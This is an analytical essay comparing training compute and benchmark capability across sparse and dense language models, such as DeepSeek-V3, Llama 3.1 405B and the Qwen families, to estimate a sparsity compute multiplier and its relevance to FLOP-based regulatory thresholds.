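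The ratio between the two models' training compute is almost the same in GPU-hours as in FLOP, partly by coincidence. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects, compares Llama's 30.8 million GPU-hours with V3's 2.6 million. Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison quoted on a weblog, described the gap as "~11X less compute". FLOP divided by GPU-hours comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per GPU for both models. Sparse models usually run slower per FLOP, but DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that V3's run reached only about 23% of its chips' theoretical peak, while Meta reports 38% to 43% for its 16-bit training. V3's advantage in GPU-hours would have been smaller with 16-bit numbers.

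Meta's scaling experiments suggested that a dense model with Llama 3.1 405B's compute budget should have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. Llama is very close to both, so its size isn't a reason to doubt the comparison. Meta chose a dense design for training stability and does not claim that dense models learn more per FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B, at 250 tokens per parameter, is much further from compute-optimal, so Alibaba could probably have reached a lower loss by training a larger model with the same compute.

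### Base-model scores

DeepSeek tested all three base models with its own software and the same settings, and counted gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. Over 31 benchmarks, V3 beat Llama on 20, tied on 6 and lost on 5. It beat Qwen2.5-72B on 28, tied on 1 and lost on 2. The next table shows some of the results. The first row is the loss on The Pile in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the other rows are percentages.

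| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-test | predicting varied text | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 84.4 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| BBH | hard, varied reasoning | 82.9 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 82.7 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | factual recall | 41.5 | 33.2 | 40.0 |
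| HellaSwag | continuing a scene | 89.2 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| RACE-High | reading comprehension | 56.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| DROP | reading with some arithmetic | 86.0 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 83.5 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 72.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

V3's biggest leads over Llama are in mathematics, code and Chinese. Three of the five benchmarks where it trails Llama test reading comprehension, which fits Abnar and colleagues' finding that sparser models do slightly worse on reading comprehension than their loss would suggest, although V3 beat Llama on DROP, another reading comprehension benchmark. V3 leads Qwen2.5-72B by 11 points on TriviaQA, second only to its 12-point lead on HumanEval. Factual recall seems to depend on total parameters, and V3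 has nine times as many as Qwen.

DeepSeek's software may have understated Llama's scores. Alibaba's report lists higher scores for the same Llama base model on eight of these benchmarks, including 61.6 instead of 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, 53.8 instead of 49.0 on MATH, and 89.0 instead of 83.5 on GSM8K. With Alibaba's figures for Llama, V3's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 2.8 on MMLU-Pro and nearly disappears on GSM8K, but remains 8 points on MATH. This comparison probably understates V3's lead, because DeepSeek's software also gave Qwen2.5-72B lower scores than Alibaba reports on most tests (54.4 against 62.1 on MATH), and V3 might have scored higher with Alibaba's settings too.

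Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, both dense models, are about equally good on these tests, although Qwen was trained with a fifth of the compute. In DeepSeek's results, each wins 14 benchmarks and they tie on 3. Qwen wins mostly on mathematics, Chinese and exam questions, and Llama on factual recall, reading and commonsense. Alibaba also describes Qwen2.5-72B as comparable to Llama 3.1 405B. So capability per FLOP already differed widely between two dense models released within a few months of each other.

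### Chat-model scores

After fine-tuning, V3's advantage was wider. DeepSeek compared the chat versions on 22 benchmarks, and V3 beat Llama on 20 and tied on 2. I.e., it didn't lose any, and several of the margins were large:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 88.6 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 73.3 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
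| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 51.1 | 49.0 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 17.1 | 9.1 | 24.9 |
| IFEval | following instructions exactly | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems, with written reasoning | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 24.5 | 23.8 | 42.0 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 73.8 | 80.0 | 90.2 |
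| AIME 2024 | harder competition mathematics | 23.3 | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended requests, judged by another model | 69.3 | 81.2 | 85.5 |

DeepSeek's scores for Llama match Meta's own on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. But on IFEval, Meta reports 88.6, which would put Llama ahead of V3.

V3's lead grew during fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution when comparing the two models by training compute. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for V3, so it barely affects the compute total, but it can change scores on mathematics and code more than doubling pretraining compute would.

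### What else differed

Besides being sparse, V3 differed from Llama in its data, attention design, number format, training objective and post-training. DeepSeek measured the effect of several of these differences by training models with and without each change. The tests in the table used sparse models with about 230 billion total parameters, except the last, which used the chat model DeepSeek-V2.5.

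| Change | Loss on The Pile | Largest gain | Gain on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 0.658 → 0.657 | HumanEval 44.5 → 53.7 | MATH 38.6 → 39.8 |
| Load balancing without an extra loss | 0.656 → 0.652 | HumanEval 40.2 → 46.3 | MATH 37.2 → 39.6 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | training loss within 0.25% | not reported | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | not applicable | MATH-500 74.6 → 83.2 | the same |

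Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, using an extra block that developers can discard after training. It probably adds a few per cent to the training compute, which the FLOP rule leaves out. It barely improved loss but raised the HumanEval score by 9 points, nearly as much as V3's lead over Llama on that test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of that gain could be noise. A dense model could use the same technique.

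Load balancing makes sparsity work better, so a dense model has no use for it. It lowered loss by 0.6%, which is worth about 13% of compute by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The 8-bit format doesn't affect the FLOP count and could only have raised V3's loss, by the equivalent of at most about 5% of compute on the same conversion.

Fine-tuning on R1's answers probably had the largest effect on the chat scores. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on solutions from an internal version of R1. When it tried this on the older V2.5, scores rose by 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench, about half of V3's leads over Llama on those tests (16.4 and 12.1 points). Meta deliberately kept Llama's post-training simple, using supervised examples and preference data instead of more complex reinforcement learning.

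Dense models also gain from training on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes scores for Qwen2.5 models retrained this way. If the 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on all 18 trillion of Qwen2.5's tokens, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as V3's. After retraining, it scored 94.3 on MATH and 62.1 on GPQA, above V3's chat model, and 72.6 on AIME. R1 itself, built on V3, scored 97.3, 71.5 and 79.8. The sparse model is therefore ahead at equal pretraining compute, but the dense model was trained on R1's answers, and R1 also had reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimates at 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the first phase alone.

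The effect of V3's attention design on its quality is harder to assess. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data the model stores about each earlier token, so it needs 70 kilobytes per token compared with Llama's 516. DeepSeek reported in its V2 paper that this method also gave better results than grouped-query attention, which Llama uses. Epoch AI thinks the method may have contributed to V3's quality but is unsure how far to trust those experiments.

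Training data is probably the biggest unknown. Meta's training text ended in 2023, and about 25% of its tokens were mathematics and reasoning and 17% were code. For V3, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code relative to V2, added more languages and removed more duplicates, but it published no test of the effect of these changes. Alibaba used its earlier models to filter text, rebalance subjects and write synthetic training data, especially in mathematics and code. The three models' relative strengths closely match these choices.

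Estimates of the size of the effect are only rough. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but treats this sixfold gain as an upper bound because the developers also used distillation. Meta found that adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems near the end of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Targeted data may therefore matter less for the largest models, at least on easy benchmarks.

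### Sparse models that got less for their compute

If sparsity reliably gave an elevenfold advantage, other sparse models of the time should have stood out as well. Alibaba's Qwen2-57B-A14B, from June 2024, has 57 billion total parameters and 14 billion active. Even if it trained on all 7 trillion tokens in the Qwen2 corpus, its compute was at most about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The dense Qwen2.5-7B, released three months later, used about 7.6 × 10²³, or 1.3 times as much. Their chat versions scored as follows in Alibaba's own tests:

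| Benchmark | Qwen2-57B-A14B (sparse) | Qwen2.5-7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| LiveBench | 31.1 | 35.9 |
| GPQA | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 75.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 91.6 |

The dense model won on all six with almost the same compute. It also had newer data and post-training, so sparsity may still have helped, but three months of other improvements at one company could outweigh whatever it contributed.

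Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released in April 2024, has about 39 billion active parameters, slightly more than V3. In Alibaba's table, its base model scores 51.6 on MMLU-Pro and 41.7 on MATH. Those scores are about level with the dense Llama 3 70B's 52.8 and 42.5, and far below the 64.4 and 61.6 that DeepSeek measured for V3. Mistral hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to compute.

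Meta switched to sparse models with Llama 4 in 2025. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. These reports are weak evidence about capability per FLOP, because they are as much about whether to publish the weights as about the model's quality.

### How much of the gap is due to sparsity

The best evidence for a large multiplier is the loss on The Pile. V3's loss was only 1.1% higher than Llama's, a gap that a dense model would need about 25% more compute to close, based on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. V3 therefore did about as well as a dense model of Llama's type trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 9 times the compute V3 used. Post-training can't explain this, because both are base models. Multi-token prediction and the 8-bit format can't explain it either, since DeepSeek found that they barely change the loss.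 The remaining possible explanations are sparsity, the attention design and the data.

Tian and colleagues' scaling law agrees with this comparison. For a design like V3's, with 8 of 256 small experts active, it gives a multiplier of about 12 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The runs used to fit the law were far smaller, so the agreement could be luck, but it does not come from fitting the law to V3.

A comparison with Qwen2.5-72B can also support a fairly large estimate of V3's compute advantage over dense models. Qwen2.5-72B used 2.4 times as much compute as V3, yet V3 beat it on nearly every benchmark. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter base model used 2.25 times the compute of its 32-billion-parameter one and scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU, 3.0 on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 on MATH. If that trend continued, a dense Qwen model would need about 4 times V3's compute to match it on MMLU, 9 times on MATH and 12 times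 on MMLU-Pro. Each trend rests on only two models, and V3's leads over Qwen2.5-72B come from DeepSeek's tests, while the trends come from Alibaba's.

Sparsity may not explain most of the compute gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, matched Llama overall with 4.9 times less training compute. Qwen used 2.4 times as much as V3, and the two ratios multiply to the full 11.5. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap is therefore between two dense models, and DeepSeek could have made the same improvements that Alibaba made over Meta.

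The loss comparison is also less reliable than it looks. Repeating the calculation with Qwen2.5-72B as the dense baseline gives a multiplier of about 50, because Qwen's loss on The Pile is so much higher. That figure is not credible. Qwen's training text evidently resembled The Pile less than Llama's did, and a similar difference could be distorting the figure of 9 in either direction. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters, and the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024) gives its training text as 8.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its loss of 0.606 implies a multiplier of only about 4 relative to Llama. V3 is somewhat sparser than V2, with 5.5% of its parameters active instead of 8.9%, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from 4 to 9. Better data and training probably account for much of it.

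Epoch AI compared V3 with a different dense model, Llama 3 70B, which used about twice V3's compute and performed significantly worse. It attributed the difference to algorithmic progress in general, including several of V3's architectural innovations, and would not be surprised if V3's data were better too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, is more sceptical. The author guesses that all improvements to learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to perhaps a factor of 10. If that is even roughly right, sparsity alone can't account for a factor of 11.5.

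These results are compatible with a multiplier from about 2 to 9. The lower part of the range seems more likely, because every estimate near the top counts the whole effect of differences between two companies' data and methods as an effect of sparsity. An earlier result also fits the lower part. According to the survey, the sparse DeepSeekMoE 16B matches the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a multiplier of 2.5, though this is also a comparison between companies.

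DeepSeek could narrow the range with one more training run. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens with the same attention design and objective, would use the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap between the two models' capabilities would show how much V3 gains from the experts left inactive for each token. The ablations in DeepSeek's report compare only sparse models.

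## Sparsity against other sources of difference in capability per FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B used about five times as much training compute as Qwen2.5-72B and scored no better, although both are dense. If two dense models can differ that much, sparsity may be just one of many efficiency gains. Training compute would then predict capability only roughly, but no worse for sparse models than for dense ones.

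Researchers who study algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, come closest to this view. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes a factor of at most 2 to sparsity, out of a total gain of over 3,000. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) finds that better training text has saved more compute than better model design.

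A formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

effective compute = FLOP × sparsity multiplier × data multiplier × all the other multipliers

Suppose that half of all models are sparse, that sparsity is worth a factor of 3, and that everything else typically moves a model's effective compute up or down by a factor of 3. A forecaster who knows only the FLOP count is typically off by a factor of 3.4, and one who also knows the architecture is off by 3, so the extra knowledge hardly helps. If sparsity is worth a factor of 7, the first forecaster is off by 4.3 and the second still by 3. (These errors are one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, with independent multipliers.)

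Even in the first case, sparsity differs from the other sources because it always shifts capability per FLOP in the same direction. Data quality varies among both sparse and dense models, so its effects largely average out over many models. FLOP counts could therefore predict each model's capability tolerably well and still underestimate sparse models as a group.

### Dense and sparse models from one developer

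Comparing models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family, removes most of the differences in data that spoil comparisons between companies. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and two sparse ones, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose names give their total and active parameters in billions. Alibaba trained all eight on about 36 trillion tokens and chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each. Because the models were trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their active parameters is also the ratio of their training compute.

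Alibaba reports that its sparse base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times their active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters, so the closest dense model by that measure is Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7.1 × 10²³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a ratio of 4.2.

Alibaba tested larger base models, both its own and other companies', on the same 15 benchmarks. The averages below cover ten of them, on knowledge, reasoning, science, mathematics and code. The compute figures assume that every Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which Alibaba has stated for the family but not for Qwen2.5-Plus specifically.

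| Base model | Type | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Dense | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | Sparse | 37 billion | 18 trillion (assumed) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sparse | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 67.9 |
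| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sparse | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 73.4 |

In the older generation, the sparse Qwen2.5-Plus and the dense Qwen2.5-72B tied, and over all 15 benchmarks they scored 70.0 and 70.2. The dense model used 1.9 times as much compute, so the multiplier is about 2. In the newer generation, the sparse model scored 3 points higher, although the dense one used 1.45 times as much compute. The sparse model led on eight of the ten tests and trailed on GPQA's science questions and on MultiPL-E, a coding test in several programming languages.

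The Qwen3 multiplier is therefore above 1.45, but we can't tell from the scores how far above. Qwen2.5-72B took 2.25 times the compute of Qwen2.5-32B and scored only 1.3 points higher. At that rate, a dense Qwen3 model would need about nine times the sparse model's compute to match its score. This estimate extrapolates from two older models, on tests where some scores are already near 90, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

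The change of model generation mattered about as much as sparsity. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B, also a dense model, by 2.9 points with 11% less training compute. For Qwen3, Alibaba had doubled the training text, generated trillions of tokens of synthetic data and filtered the mixture more finely. Results also depend on who runs the tests. DeepSeek-V3 beat Qwen2.5-72B on nearly every benchmark in DeepSeek's tests, but led by only 0.4 points in Alibaba's.

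The Qwen3 comparison isn't controlled, even though the models share training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on more than 1,100 tokens per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a dense model of about 240 billion parameters, which would probably have scored higher. The sparse model had spare capacity in its idle experts that the dense model lacked, so the comparison probably makes sparsity look better than a comparison of two compute-optimal models would. It still reflects what developers get in practice, because they now deliberately overtrain both kinds of model.

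O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared Qwen3 models in a different way. They fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets and plotted the loss of the dense models against size. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the loss expected of a dense model with 8.5 billion parameters, the median over the datasets and settings. That is 2.6 times its active size, well short of Alibaba's factor of 5. All three sparse models they tried fell roughly at the geometric mean of active and total parameters:

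dense equivalent ≈ √(active × total)

Dividing by the active parameters gives a compute multiplier of √(total / active) for models trained on the same text. The multiplier is 3.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3.3 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. It would be 4.3 for a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, which is within the range of 2 to 9 that comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama allows.

The formula rests on only three models. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned releases of the sparse models but base versions of the dense ones, so part of the gap may come from Alibaba's earlier post-training. They also fine-tuned the two larger sparse models only once per dataset, at default settings. One of these, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, reached a lower loss than the 32-billion-parameter dense model on two of the four datasets, although the formula equates it to a dense model of about 16 billion parameters.

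Alibaba released another such pair in its Qwen3.5 family, the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. If both trained on the same text, equal scores would imply a multiplier of about 9. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as a matched pair and reports that the largest activation in the sparse network was 14 times smaller than in the dense one. This is a difference in how the two models compute and is not evidence about their capability.

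### Capability across many models

Any one pair of models can be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare many. Compute predicts capability because more compute lowers pretraining loss, and lower loss raises capability. Sparsity mainly affects the relationship between compute and loss, but the best cross-model regression covers only the relationship between loss and capability.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a linear formula to the scores of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number. The formula predicts a model's score from the base model's log-perplexity (its loss) and the release date, and it explained 90% of the variance. It has no term for architecture, although the models had between 8 billion and a trillion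 parameters and almost certainly included both dense and sparse ones.

This result gives some support to the view that a given loss indicates the same capability in sparse and dense models, as most of the evidence on few-shot scores suggested. The evidence isn't conclusive, because newer models tend to be sparser. The release-date term could therefore be absorbing some effect of sparsity, and with only 19 models, the two effects are hard to separate.

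In the fit, scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Pretraining loss accounts for only the other half, so a FLOP count can explain at most that half by predicting loss.

Ivanov's regression can't show whether sparse models sit above a line of capability against FLOP, because it didn't use training compute. There is a small hint that they do among Alibaba's six models, where DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Plus used about as much compute as the dense Qwen2.5-32B and scored one to two points higher. The three sparse models' scores spread over 6 points with compute differing by a factor of only 1.4, while the three dense models' scores spread over 4 points with compute differing by a factor of 2.25. Sparse models may scatter more, as Wan and colleagues' work on shapes would suggest, but here most of the spread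 comes from one newer model with newer data. A proper test would regress capability on FLOP with separate terms for architecture and release date, over models whose developers publish token counts.

### Sparsity's share of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) produced the standard early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted scaling laws to hundreds of published models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of some 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Changes in the scaling exponents contributed almost nothing to this gain, so a better algorithm reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

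To find out where those gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They also trained LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. Loss fell more slowly with compute for LSTMs, with an exponent of 0.067 against 0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

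Extending those curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, gave this breakdown:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including sparsity | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,400 | 100% |

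Sparsity's factor of 2 accounts for most of the 2.6 and about 8.5% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies, including one on image models and the comparison by Li and colleagues, rather than measuring it. They offered it as an upper bound because sparse models are hard to test at small scale. In much of the controlled evidence, the factor is 3 or more when models have many experts. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that recipes for scaling the number of experts have improved since 2023 and may help more at larger scales. Replacing the 2 with Tian and colleagues' 7 raises sparsity's share to about a fifth.

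The total is much less certain than the share. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000. Multiplying separately measured gains also overstates their combined effect. Based on the separate gains, Gundlach and colleagues expected their Transformer to beat the LSTM by a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. Nobody knows whether sparsity overlaps with other improvements in the same way. If it does, sparsity's multiplier would be smaller in a modern model than in an old one.

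The choice of baseline can also make sparsity look more or less important than it is. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, across a series of ever larger sparse Transformers, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers. Dense Transformers are the relevant baseline for predicting capability from compute today, and on these numbers a single correction for sparsity would be enough.

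Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses sparsity as an example of a gain that grows with compute. In the example, the multiplier is 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵, numbers which Davidson says are made up. The multiplier therefore grows by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the rate in Tian and colleagues' law but far above the 5% to 9% in the Warsaw fits.

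Patel and Han's experiment shows how large multipliers other than sparsity can be. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both dense. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text gave a factor of 12.0 and six years of improvements in recipes gave a factor of 3.7, judged by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The two gains were mostly independent.

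A factor of 12 is larger than nearly every controlled estimate for sparsity, but it compares datasets from 2019 and 2025, and two models released in the same year would differ by less. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets fall within a factor of 3 of one another. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They think sparsity mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by easing limits on memory and training time. If they are right, a multiplier at fixed FLOP leaves out part of sparsity's value.

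*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post, estimates that Muon, a newer method of updating weights, improves compute efficiency by about a factor of 2. It also finds differences in compute efficiency of more than a factor of 10 on HellaSwag among families of dense models, without synthetic data or distillation. Both figures are as large as many estimates for sparsity.

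*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. At that rate, a sparsity multiplier of 3 equals about a year of general progress, and a multiplier of 7 equals less than two years. This comparison counts sparsity twice, because sparsity is itself part of general progress. The yearly rate is also uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI puts it at several times a year and possibly ten or more, warns that relaxing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

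### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these estimates treat progress as fairly smooth, but OpenAI's record doesn't look smooth at all. In November 2026, its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity as a common measure of progress. The paper also gave the perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on unpublished code from the company's codebase.

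In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute along a fixed curve can't make the decline speed up. Under a power law, each further multiple of compute reduces loss by less, so the decline should slow down. Suppose OpenAI's compute grew 4.1-fold a year up to 2026, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and that this alone caused the slow decline. Compute would then have to grow by a factor of at least 4.1^7.1 a year, or more than 20,000, to cause the fast one. So either the growth of compute or the loss reached with a given amount of compute changed abruptly.

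gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks both happened, for ordinary reasons. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had a large stock of unused compute to grow into. The slow stretch would then be the unusual one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart in a compatible way, with little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

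If gw is right, a curve of loss against compute fitted to OpenAI's models up to 2025 would have badly underrated the 2026 models, whatever their architecture. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus of METR, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The record doesn't show how much of that efficiency, if any, comes from sparser designs, because OpenAI listed losses by date, not by FLOP or activation ratio.

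The chart's test is made of code, which would favor recent models because they train on more of it. Mowshowitz also notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov's findings ease the concern about code a little, because perplexity on code, web text and miscellaneous text gave nearly the same results among open models.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

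In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) argues that pretraining loss is an excellent predictor of a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but doesn't reflect later changes, such as those from reinforcement learning. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's index, where Epoch AI itself lists o3 at 147. A gap of 22 points is about 16 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, but these models also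 use much more compute for every answer, which a model's training total does not include.

Reinforcement learning has so far produced far more capability per FLOP than pretraining did, and a single training-compute total that covers both doesn't show the difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes the clearest case of a more capable model using less training compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but became the best model available because OpenAI had put its limited compute into post-training.

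The gain also depends on the tasks used in reinforcement learning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on WeirdML, which allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The gain may also depend on when a company began large-scale reinforcement learning. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes, as nostalgebraist suspects, two 2025 models trained with equal FLOP could have differed in capability only because one company had started earlier.

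Sparsity and reinforcement learning aren't entirely separate multipliers, though. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, and a sparse model needs less compute for this. Patel and Han say that frontier developers now train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as is compute-optimal, partly to reduce the compute this stage needs. A developer who does a lot of reinforcement learning therefore has another reason to choose a sparse design, and some of the gains that seem to come from good post-training may come from more efficient sampling.

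### Comparing one sparse design with another

Sparse models are now standard at the frontier, so developers choose between sparse designs more often than between dense and sparse ones. Davidson guesses that companies measure their efficiency gains by estimating how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's model. If a company's last model was already sparse, that calculation includes no dense baseline.

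Designs have been getting sparser. A table in *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts active parameters at 9% to 10% of the total in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 4.3% in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Qwen3.5 activates 11 of its 512 experts, while Qwen3 activates 8 of 128. O'Neill and colleagues' formula makes the newer Qwen design worth about 1.6 times as much per FLOP as the older one, and Tian and colleagues' law, with expert size held fixed, makes it worth about 1.9 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, and each is about as large as the whole factor that Gundlach and colleagues allow for sparsity.

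Yet the activation ratio poorly predicts the capability of released models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 402 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, almost the same ratio as the newest Qwen design. Its base model averaged 67.8 on the ten benchmarks in the earlier table, level with DeepSeek-V3, which has more than twice as many active parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 5.5 points more than either, with the fewest total parameters of the three and the largest share of them active. Its training used about 1.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, which seems too little to explain the lead. Alibaba's newer data and longer training are the likelier reasons.

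## Whether one FLOP threshold treats dense and sparse models alike

A law that uses training compute to select models for extra scrutiny can be neutral between dense and sparse models in two senses. It is neutral in counting if it counts every model's FLOP by the same rule, and neutral in outcome if equally capable models fall on the same side of the threshold. A plain FLOP threshold is neutral in counting almost by definition, but it is neutral in outcome only if the compute multiplier is close to 1, and nearly all the estimates are higher.

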